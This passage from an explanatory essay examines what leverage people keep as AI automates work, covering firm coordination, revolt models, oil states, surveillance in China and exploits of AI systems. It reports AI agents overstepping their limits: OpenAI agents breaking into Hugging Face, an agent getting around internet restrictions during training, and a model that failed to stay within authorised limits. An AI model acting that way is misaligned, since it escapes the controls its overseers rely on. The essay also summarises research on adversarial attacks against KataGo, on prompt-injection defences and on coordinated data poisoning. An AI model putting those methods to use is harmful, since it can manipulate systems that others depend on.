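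The wages that other firms pay help to keep the town busy. This creates two stable outcomes, one in which nearly every firm keeps its staff and one in which nearly every firm automates. Unlike the ten firms, a firm here does better to keep its staff if it expects the others to keep theirs. A believable announcement could then be enough to avoid the worse outcome, but fear could also cause it, if firms lay people off because they expect others to.

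Banerjee and Wang propose a permanent tax or subsidy to correct for the spending lost to layoffs, plus temporary support to get firms out of the worse outcome. They would keep the temporary support until firms no longer had reason to fear a wave of layoffs, which takes longer than getting past the tipping point.

However, Banerjee and Wang's own numbers suggest that this opportunity is narrow. In their central illustration, both outcomes are possible only if AI can replace between about 36 and 39 per cent of each team. Below that range, all firms keep their staff, and above it, they all automate regardless of what they expect other firms to do. Allowing wages to fall as firms automate narrows the range further. Banerjee and Wang don't offer these figures as estimates, but even in their most favourable scenario the range is only eight percentage points wide. As AI improves, an industry could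 pass through this range before its firms had reached an agreement.

### Why revolts are hard to predict

People deciding whether to protest also watch one another. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins.

In his best-known example, a hundred people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window without any encouragement. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins in, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all hundred are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join in, because everyone else would need to see at least two people rioting first.

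The two crowds are almost identical. The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51, too little for an opinion poll to detect, yet a reporter would probably describe the first crowd as an angry mob and the second as a lone vandal. Granovetter found similar jumps in less contrived crowds. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about six people riot when the spread is just below a critical value, and almost everyone does when it is just above.

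How many people must act before others join also depends on whose actions people can see. The Swing rioters of 1830 mostly reacted to riots within a few miles, so counties with the same grievances could riot or stay quiet depending on who lived near whom.

The economist Timur Kuran added that people often hide what they think. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he argued that many East Europeans had privately disliked their communist governments for years but pretended otherwise because dissent was dangerous. Each person who pretended made the regime look more popular and gave others a reason to keep quiet. When some people began to protest openly in 1989, others learned that their own views were shared, and governments that had seemed secure fell within weeks. Kuran cites a survey taken in East Germany a year later, in which 5 per cent of respondents said they had expected a peaceful revolution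 and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

The two theories make revolt hard to predict, even for participants. In Granovetter's model, one person's threshold can determine whether a crowd acts, and in Kuran's, people hide their thresholds. This undermines confident forecasts on both sides of the argument about AI, because a single incident could set off a walkout in a quiet workforce, while a furious workforce might never follow the first person to strike.

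Kuran's theory probably fits AI better in some places than in others. An employee whose manager is proud of the new software has a reason to praise it in meetings, and a citizen of an authoritarian state has a stronger one. But American voters freely tell pollsters that AI does more harm than good, so they may have less hidden anger that could surface later. Jedlička thinks whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them, so forecasters also have to predict public opinion. He also notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier victims of automation.

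A cascade can bring people onto the streets without a leader or a plan. It doesn't solve the problem of the ten firms, because they still gain by automating after the protest. To solve it, the protesters have to win something, such as a law, that changes what firms earn by automating.

### Pressure that spreads between systems

People who lose economic power could use the state to protect themselves, and use public opinion to keep the state on their side. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would work for long, because economic power, the state and public opinion are all under pressure at once, and the pressures on each "bleed into the others".

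Suppose a country taxes automation to save jobs. Companies that would profit from automating have a reason to fight the tax, and the more they have already automated, the more money they have for lobbyists and advertising. Voters could resist this if they cared enough about human work, but the same companies would try to change their minds, with help from AI. Using the state to protect the economy therefore shifts the burden to the state, and relying on culture to protect the state shifts it to culture.

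Some of the pressure comes from existing rules. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an employer who hires a person must deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, few of which apply to an AI system. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI might soon replace. That would leave fewer people able to take the work back if the public changed its mind.

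This mechanism is plausible but hasn't been measured, and the evidence so far is mixed. In the American votes on data centres, the industry's side lost nearly everywhere despite its far larger budget, and the pressure that spread from voters to investors and then to OpenAI helped residents. But those voters still had jobs and incomes, and the argument by Kulveit and colleagues is about what happens once people have lost them.

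If Jedlička is right that people whose livelihoods depend on AI will side with its owners, some ordinary workers would oppose restraining AI, as the American electricians who build data centres already do. People would then disagree about whether to restrain AI at all, which is a harder problem than getting people who already agree to act.

### Stopping development and stopping deployment

Most proposals to slow AI focus on development, the building of more capable models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks stopping deployment, the use of those models throughout the economy, would be a "way harder problem". He argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that nations, firms and individuals are all competing, and that if AI gives them a better way to get something done, it is hard to see how anyone would stop them from using it. Rules against deployment would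 have to cover far more places than a ban on building the systems.

Mowshowitz has doubts about the usual proposals. A firm could avoid a tax on AI income by having people act on AI's advice and reporting the income as human. A rule that a person must approve each decision would be expensive, and firms in countries without the rule would have an advantage. The person might also be a figurehead who doesn't understand the decision and knows she could lose her job for disputing it. He expects social norms against handing too much to AI to break down under the same incentives, unless people can identify and punish violators.

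A handful of companies build the most capable models, while millions of employers could use them, so Mowshowitz is probably right that nobody could police every office in the economy. But people have sometimes found it easier to keep a technology out of a particular place than to stop its development. The European Union kept out most genetically modified crops, and American dockworkers kept fully automated terminals off the East Coast. People who want to protect a few kinds of work, such as nursing or teaching, face a smaller task than policing every office and don't need the whole world to agree.

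### Changing the payoffs

The ten firms are trapped only as long as the numbers in the table stay the same. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists five conditions that together produce this kind of failure, and removing any one of them prevents it. For example, the problem disappears if a central authority can bind all the players. Governments regularly use such power. They make every food company pay for hygiene, so no company loses business by keeping its kitchen clean.

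A contract can achieve some of the same result without covering every firm. Suppose six of the ten firms agree to keep their staff, and the agreement lapses if any of them leaves. The other four automate, so each signatory loses 8. If a signatory pulls out, all ten firms automate and it loses 10 instead, so each of the six has a reason to stay. The four outsiders do better, gaining 2 each, which makes it hard to find six firms willing to sign.

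Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give less attention to agreements that a third party enforces. In their analysis, workers bargain only with their own employer, and firms can only make voluntary promises to each other. A union that covers a whole industry can impose the same terms on every competitor and strike against any that breaks them. The East Coast port contract works roughly this way, as did the agreement that kept firemen on American diesel trains.

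Coordination is also easier when fewer firms are involved. If the same total loss of 20 fell on two firms instead of ten, each would bear 10 and would have nothing to gain by automating. Few companies can afford to build the most capable AI models, so they can watch one another, and a government can regulate them, more easily than if there were thousands of employers.

Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that restraint may even be in a single company's interest. She questioned the common assumption that AI companies are in an arms race that nobody can leave. In an ordinary arms race, the winner gains an advantage over the loser. But if the winner is likely to get a machine that nobody can control, a company is better off stopping, even if its rivals continue and there is no agreement.

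Her argument depends on what the company believes. A company that thinks the danger is small will carry on, and even one that thinks it is large may race if it expects a more careless rival to finish first. The argument also applies much better to dangerous systems than to ones that displace people. An AI company would suffer from a catastrophe along with everyone else, but when a bank uses the company's model to replace 5,000 clerks, most of the harm falls on the clerks.

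### The 2026 pledges to slow down

The leaders of several AI companies publicly discussed slowing down in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one it could take alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's view, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg instead implied that the industry had no need to slow down together, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

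On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it was voluntary and could not be enforced in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Its reported terms also did not limit how fast the companies could go. The federal government could have turned the pledges into law, and OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules earlier that month. But Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

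Competition had already weakened one of Anthropic's promises. In February the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Managers at the ten firms would have a similar reason not to hold back while their rivals went ahead.

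The companies did slow some of their work, but mostly in response to their own accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training, and OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer.

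These pauses support Grace's argument. Each company stopped because it had reason to fear its own systems, and it didn't wait for its rivals. But the pauses are weak evidence that companies can hold one another to a common pace. The summer pauses came before the pledges, and each company could decide when to resume. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day after signing the accord. Neither company broke a promise, because neither had promised to stop releasing models.

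The outside evaluators working inside each company may be the most useful part, because they could let companies see what the others are doing. Without that, companies can't hold one another to an agreement. Somebody would still have to penalize cheating enough to deter it. Even then, the agreement would cover only the companies that build new models, and an employer could keep replacing its staff with the models already on sale.

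## What leverage do people keep when their work is no longer needed?

Even if companies don't hold one another back, workers can still strike as long as their employer needs some of their work. How much a strike disrupts a business depends mainly on whether it can run without the tasks people still do, and much less on how many tasks have been automated. Governments have also needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out orders, and AI might reduce that need too.

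### A strike at a mostly automated firm

Suppose an insurer settles 1,000 claims a day, earns £50 on each and employs 100 people to settle them. It then automates 80 per cent of the work and keeps 20 of the employees.

Those 20 people might handle the 200 most complicated claims while machines settle the other 800. If the people strike, the insurer loses a fifth of its output, worth £10,000 a day, but can recover some of that later because complicated claims can wait. If machines instead do most of the work on every claim and a person has to approve each payment, the same 20 people can stop all 1,000 claims and cost the insurer £50,000 a day.

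| Share of work automated | Staff left | Daily loss if their work can wait | Daily loss if every claim needs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| 50% | 50 | £25,000 | £50,000 |
| 80% | 20 | £10,000 | £50,000 |
| 95% | 5 | £2,500 | £50,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every insurance claim needs a person, the workers' combined leverage doesn't fall until machines take over the last task. Until then, each remaining worker gains leverage as others leave. A strike costs the insurer £50,000 a day whether it has 100 staff or five, so the cost per striker rises from £500 to £10,000. A union can also afford to support five strikers for much longer than a hundred. If the five won a large pay rise, automation might seem to have done workers no harm, even though 95 of their colleagues had gone.

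Workers who do the last task a company hasn't automated can threaten to strike, but that leverage is hard to keep. If five people do that task at an insurer, a few managers could probably cover for them for a month, and the more a strike would cost the insurer, the more it gains by automating the task. London's newspaper compositors could stop an edition in 1978, but they lost that power almost overnight in 1986, when Murdoch began printing at Wapping.

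Leverage could therefore last until late in the process and then fall suddenly. Economic models partly support this. Kulveit and colleagues include a chart, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines take over the last ones. Wages probably collapse early because everyone who has lost other work competes for the few jobs left. The insurer could then easily find someone else to approve its payments, unless the job required rare skills or a licence.

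Workers may also lose leverage before their employer automates anything. In *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024), Leduc and Liu present a model, fitted to US data, in which the threat of automation holds wages down because an employer who could buy a machine has less reason to agree to a raise. But they infer this effect from changes in wages, vacancies and unemployment rather than from observed negotiations.

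Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) has more direct evidence on wages. It compares American local labour markets and estimates that one more industrial robot per thousand workers reduced wages by about 0.4 per cent. This estimate can't separate the effect of weaker bargaining from the effect of employers needing fewer people.

A small group that controls an essential task is the most likely to lose its leverage suddenly. Most other workers would probably lose theirs more gradually, as Hyundai's Korean workers may while the company prepares its robots in Georgia.

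### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials

Someone without a job can't strike, but her government may still need her. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has done much to keep governments responsive, in dictatorships as well as democracies.

Most governments depend heavily on taxing their citizens, so they have a reason to keep those citizens healthy, educated and productive. They also need most people to pay without being forced, because collecting taxes from millions of unwilling people would be very expensive. Similarly, a government that wants a motivated army from the general population has a reason to give that population schools and political rights.

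Soldiers and police may also overthrow a government that badly mistreats the communities they come from, or stand aside while others do. Individual officers and officials can refuse orders too. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because KGB special forces would not storm the Russian parliament.

AI could weaken all of these constraints at once. A government could tax the profits of AI companies instead of wages, watch the population with software and replace some soldiers with autonomous weapons. If the government kept control of those systems, they would not refuse orders on grounds of conscience or build a rival power base, as a general might. The government could also spot protests early and break them up more easily.

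Replacing lost wages with government payments could weaken people's leverage further. Suppose the government gets most of its revenue from AI companies instead of households, and sends every household a monthly payment. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the government would then have economic leverage over its citizens, because it could threaten to stop the payments and they would have few taxes to withhold in return.

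### Oil and democracy

Some governments already rely mainly on income such as oil revenue. These rentier states offer a rough test of what happens when a government can fund itself without taxing its people.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and several other factors. He found some evidence for three explanations: oil money lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for stronger security forces, and it makes a country richer without the changes in education and work that usually help people to organise.

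Haber and Menaldo disputed the claim that oil and mineral wealth makes countries less democratic in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Weak institutions may keep a country from developing other industries, which makes it look dependent on oil, and may also keep it undemocratic. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases starting before the country produced any oil, and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to reduce democracy.

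Andersen and Ross reanalysed those data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did make a transition to democracy less likely, but only after the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until that decade, when many governments took control of their oil industries. This fits the theory that the harm comes from money reaching the government, although other things also changed in the 1970s.

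The evidence that oil helps dictatorships last is stronger than the evidence that it destroys democracies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. Its example is only partly reassuring, because oil provides about 30 per cent of its government's revenue and Norwegians still pay high taxes. No democracy has yet stopped needing its people's work entirely, so whether one would survive is unknown.

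### The Intelligence Curse

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money, and they can threaten the powerful by voting or revolting. An AI that could do nearly all human work would remove the first reason. They think such an AI would resemble oil more than a steam engine, because a few companies and states would control it and could live off the income.

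Most parents would probably still prefer a human teacher, but Drago and Laine worry that the government would no longer gain anything from funding schools, since the pupils would never become taxpayers. A country that taxed its AI companies heavily to pay for schools or a basic income might also fall behind countries that didn't.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's revenue. If rich countries came to rely on taxing AI companies about as heavily as Saudi Arabia relies on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

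But not all oil states neglect their people. Drago and Laine cite Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Oman reduced child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think Oman did better because its ruler faced a serious threat of revolt, which gave him a reason to share the money.

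Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would help people in an automated dictatorship. A ruler can later withdraw concessions made under threat, and Drago and Laine expect surveillance and autonomous drones to make revolt much harder. They put more faith in strong democratic institutions, established before the money arrives, and in an economy that keeps people's work at its centre.

The oil comparison probably understates the danger in one respect, because oil states still need people to run the wells, staff the ministries and guard the palace, whereas the AI that Drago and Laine imagine could do all of this. But it probably overstates the danger to established democracies, since most of the worst-governed oil states had weak institutions to begin with. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil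 but that those with fairly strong democracies avoided this.

### When elites share power

Oman's rulers gave people services but kept power for themselves. Elites sometimes share power as well. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote to prevent revolution, because people would not have believed a promise of money alone.

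Their later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), gives the simplest version of their condition for revolt. The poor gain from a revolt if θ > μ, where θ is the share of national income that goes to the elite and μ is the share that a revolt would destroy. Suppose income is 100 a year, and the elite gets 60 and the poor get 40. If a revolt would destroy 30, the poor would have the remaining 70 a year afterwards instead of 40.

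Offering the poor money may not prevent a revolt if they can revolt only this year, perhaps because the army is fighting abroad. Once the army returns, the elite can stop paying. Even if the elite handed over its entire income this year, the poor would get 100 now and 40 in each of the next nine years, or 460 in all. A revolt would bring them 700 over the same ten years. To prevent it, the elite has to offer something that will last after the army returns, such as the vote, which lets the poor tax the rich every year.

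The model also implies that people who are often able to revolt may be less likely to get the vote. If the poor in this example could threaten the elite in five of the ten years, they could get up to 100 in each of those years and 40 in each of the others. That adds up to 700, as much as they would gain from a revolt, so the elite could buy peace without sharing power.

In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2018), Castañeda Dower and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in Russia. When the tsar's government created local assemblies in the 1860s, it gave peasants less representation in districts where they had rebelled more often. This supports the general reasoning, but the exact conditions in the original model are less certain because Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction to it.

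Automation would change both sides of the calculation. People with little to lose have more reason to revolt. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson expect the threat to be greatest at times such as recessions. If machines raised the elite's share of income from 60 to 90 percent, the poor would have only 10 percent to lose.

But a revolt also needs some chance of success. Suppose failure leaves the poor with nothing. When they have 40 and could win 70, they need more than a 57 per cent chance of success to make a revolt worthwhile. When they have only 10, just over 14 per cent is enough. Mass unemployment could therefore make people willing to take much greater risks, but if automated policing cut their chance of success to 5 per cent, the elite would still have little to fear.

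An elite that expected its machines to make revolt impossible would also have a reason to stall, perhaps by offering generous payments for a few years and withdrawing them later. People who foresaw this would do better to insist on lasting rights while they could still revolt, but even the vote is a weak guarantee if the government can later cancel elections without anyone's help.

### The Reform Act of 1832

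The Swing riots, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines, offer a rare chance to test the theory because they took place mostly between two British general elections. The main issue in the second election, in the spring of 1831, was whether to reform Parliament. The Whigs wanted to give more property owners the vote and the new industrial cities seats, while most Tories opposed this. At most 3 per cent of the English population could vote.

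Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each additional riot increased the share of seats won there by the Whigs and their Radical allies by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for earlier election results and local conditions. On this estimate, the riots raised the reformers' average share from 42.9 to 48.1 per cent. This increase is nearly two-fifths of the actual rise to 56.6 per cent, although Aidt and Franck describe it as about half.

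The riots don't match the results of the 1830 election, which was held before most of them took place. They should match if rioters and reformers lived in the same places for some other reason, as the main objection says they might have. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect, which suggests that voters reacted to violence they had seen for themselves. The riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, and when Aidt and Franck based their estimates on each constituency's travelling time from there, the effect was even larger.

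*What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* found less support for the theory among members of Parliament. In March 1831, before the election, the Commons had approved the reform bill by 302 votes to 301. Rural riots had no measurable influence on how members voted. Urban unrest had some, but petitions and peaceful campaigning mattered more, and some members supported the bill because their counties would gain seats. These results don't contradict the earlier ones, since most members did not live in the constituencies they represented and may never have seen the riots there.

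Fear of revolt still influenced Britain's rulers. Earl Grey, the Whig prime minister, told the House of Lords in November 1830 that he was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow". In May 1832, after the Lords had blocked the Reform Bill and unrest had spread through the industrial towns, the king agreed to create enough new lords to pass it. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report that threats of revolution also led to democratic reforms elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

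The Reform Act did not give the vote to the labourers who rioted. It roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4 and 6 per cent of the population, but the new voters were mostly owners and tenants of valuable property. Most farm labourers had to wait until 1884. The riots helped bring about a reform that other people designed and benefited from. The same could happen again if displaced workers rioted and better-connected groups negotiated the settlement.

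### Facial recognition and protest in China

Grey's government had to worry about revolt partly because it could not see one coming. China's local governments have tried to solve that problem with facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether this worked. They used news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and a database of almost three million government contracts.

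Police and other security agencies bought more facial recognition in the three months after local unrest. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation led to an increase in purchases of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Agencies had bought only slightly more just before the unrest, which suggests that they were reacting to it.

Testing whether the purchases prevented later protests was harder, because the places that bought the most also had the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day but is unrelated to what the police bought the year before. When the weather favoured protest, unrest rose less in places that already had more police AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by more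 than half, but cameras alone made no clear difference.

AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on protest, so the effect of police AI probably didn't just reflect how well a city was run. But Beraja and colleagues could not randomly assign the systems to places, and their main estimate is not very precise. They also stress that China's political stability does not depend mainly on AI. Favourable weather kept most of its effect on protest even where the police had more AI, so the technology made protest less likely but not impossible.

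Departments that bought the technology also hired fewer police a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is a small step towards the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which a government needs fewer people who might refuse an order. Within two years of their first contract with a security agency in a troubled area, the companies selling the technology had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, many of them for commercial customers. Protests had therefore helped to fund better AI, some of which governments could use against later protests.

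### Who enforces the rights of people who don't work?

A common reply is that people have rights whether or not anyone needs their labour. Few retired people work, for example, yet they vote in large numbers, own property, can sue the government and receive pensions that politicians are afraid to cut. If everyone could live like a pensioner, the end of work might not be so bad.

However, pensioners live in a society that still needs most of its people. Their children pay taxes and serve in the police, and younger workers tolerate the cost of pensions partly because they expect to collect one. The rights of a whole population that nobody needed would depend much more on the people, or machines, that enforce them.

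Votes count only if officials report them honestly and the losers leave office. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), the political scientist Adam Przeworski suggested one reason losers do leave. An election shows roughly how many people would be on each side in a fight, so the smaller side does better to accept defeat. This reasoning assumes that the larger side would win, which might not be true if the smaller side had an automated army.

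Votes can help people protect their other rights. In *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, Aidt and Leon-Ablan found that places that gained representation in 1832 later sent more petitions to Parliament, partly because civic groups there became more active. Voters are also used to being consulted, and many officials believe they should be. These habits and beliefs can outlast the conditions that created them, perhaps for generations.

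Property may be better protected, because the rich also depend on property rights. The owner of a data centre has only a legal claim to it, so he would be taking a risk by encouraging the government to ignore such claims. If ordinary people owned shares in AI companies, they would have an income that didn't depend on a job or state payments. But most people own too little to live on, and a government can respect the property of the powerful while taking everyone else's.

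Winning in court did not stop the Cherokee from losing their land. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, which the court had no soldiers to enforce, and six years later federal troops forced most of the Cherokee to move west. Georgia's settlers wanted the Cherokee's land, not their labour. Black South Africans under apartheid, by contrast, had few legal rights and no vote in national elections, but the economy could not run without their labour. Their strikes helped to end the system, along with foreign sanctions and other pressures.

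Spending gives people influence over companies, but only if they have an income that those they want to influence can't cut off. A boycott by wage earners can hurt a supermarket. If the same people lived on state payments, the supermarket would still want their business, but they could not use their spending against the government that paid them. Companies that sold mostly to other companies and to governments would have less reason to care about them.

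These rights therefore still depend on the government needing someone's cooperation. A country could try to preserve that need by requiring people to count votes, command armed forces and carry out court orders. Like the insurer's last five employees, those people could stop the whole process by refusing to do their part.

Keeping people in these posts would probably slow decisions, and Kulveit and colleagues expect military and economic rivalry to push governments towards faster, automated ones. The people in these posts would need real authority to refuse, or they would be figureheads. Voters would have to insist on that authority while governments still depended on them for taxes and recruits.

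## Can people exploit the weaknesses of automated systems?

People who have lost their work to an automated system can't strike, but they might still be able to make the system fail. Many of these systems are brittle, and people have exploited this to beat a superhuman game-playing program, strand driverless taxis and get free goods from an AI shopkeeper. But an exploit rarely wins a concession by itself, and AI can exploit people's weaknesses too.

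### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free Go program that learned mostly by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. It chooses each move by combining a neural network's assessment of the position with a search through possible continuations, and a longer search makes it stronger.

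In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could test how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but had no access to the network's inner workings.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

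The researchers trained another attacker against the repaired program, and it found a deeper flaw. The attacker steers KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually puts its own chance of winning above 99 per cent, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. This attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Against an unrepaired version that searched ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour, the attacker won 72 per cent of 50 games.

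Both attackers play Go so badly that human amateurs can beat them. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the second attacker's games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

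This is good evidence that a system can be superhuman on average and still have a weakness a person can exploit, but weaker evidence that people would find such weaknesses themselves. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw. Training the second attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

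### Trying to repair the flaw

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with rings. The existing attacker soon lost nearly every game. After more training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against the updated program when the program examined about 4,000 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): a later version of KataGo with much more of this training, a version that went through nine rounds of attack and defence, and a new program that used a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each one. The table shows how often these attackers won when the defending program searched about 65,000 positions per move.

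| Repair | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| More practice from ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

All three attackers used some variant of the ring. Humans can defend against every variant about equally easily, but the programs did not generalise from one to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated flaw in the December 2023 version of KataGo, which sometimes gave away two stones for no reason. An attacker that exploited this won 91 per cent of games against a version that searched only 512 positions.

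The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research group FAR.AI, one attacker won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, but only 27 per cent when it examined about 65,000. Defending against known attacks also took relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

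More recent work has found a similar contest over AI agents, which read documents and take actions such as sending messages or making payments. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against text that carries hidden instructions for an agent. It rewrites each attack until the attack gets past the defence, so a defender who learns to detect one version soon faces another. The most robust defences restricted where an agent could get the details of an action, such as the account number for a payment, instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

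An owner who can't remove a weakness may still be able to limit what anyone can do with it. A bank, for example, can freeze an account, reverse a payment or ask a person to check. KataGo's owner has fewer options because the program has to keep playing under the rules of Go.

### Users who coordinate their data

Many automated systems learn from data about the people they evaluate, so those people can influence a system without finding a flaw in it. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a group of users agree to change their data in the same way. They concluded that a very small share of users can have considerable control over what a platform's system learns.

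Suppose a freelancing site uses a program to tag résumés with skills. Some freelancers agree to add the same rare formatting symbol to their résumés and to list themselves as database administrators. If the program trains on enough of these résumés, it learns to give the "database administrator" tag to any résumé that contains the symbol.

Hardt and colleagues call the smallest share of users who can achieve a chosen rate of success the critical mass. If the program learns as well as possible from its data, and members can change both their résumés and their tags, the critical mass is at most

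Δξ / (1 − S + Δξ)

S is the chosen success rate, the chance that a résumé gets the group's tag once someone adds the symbol. ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the symbol. Δ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly those ordinary résumés point to a different tag.

For example, in the least favourable case (Δ = 1), about 1 per cent of users is enough for a 90 per cent success rate if one ordinary résumé in a thousand contains the symbol. If one in ten contains it, the group may need half of all users. A rare symbol works better because the program has little other evidence about what it means.

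Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, training a language model more than 2,000 times. When they changed both the text and the tags, they could reliably control the model's output by altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 résumés used for training. When they changed only the text, they had to alter about 10 per cent of the résumés that already had the desired tag, or between 1 and 5 per cent of the whole dataset. Even then, the model included the tag but did not reliably rank it first.

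The text-only result is probably closer to what workers could achieve, since a platform often sets the tags itself. The researchers also used a fixed dataset, so nobody at a company was looking for strange symbols or removing accounts. Ben-Dov and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, found that a group's success depends heavily on the learning method, which the platform chooses.

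Even a small group has to persuade people to join. In a model by Hardt and colleagues, joining is worthwhile only if S > c / (1 − γ), where S is the group's success rate, c is the cost of taking part and γ is the share of the benefit that outsiders get anyway. If complete success is worth 1, taking part costs 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, people will join once the group is large enough to achieve a success rate above 40 per cent. If outsiders get 90 per cent of the benefit, nobody gains by joining, however successful the group is. The résumé example is vulnerable to this, because any freelancer who hears about the symbol can add it later without helping to train the program.

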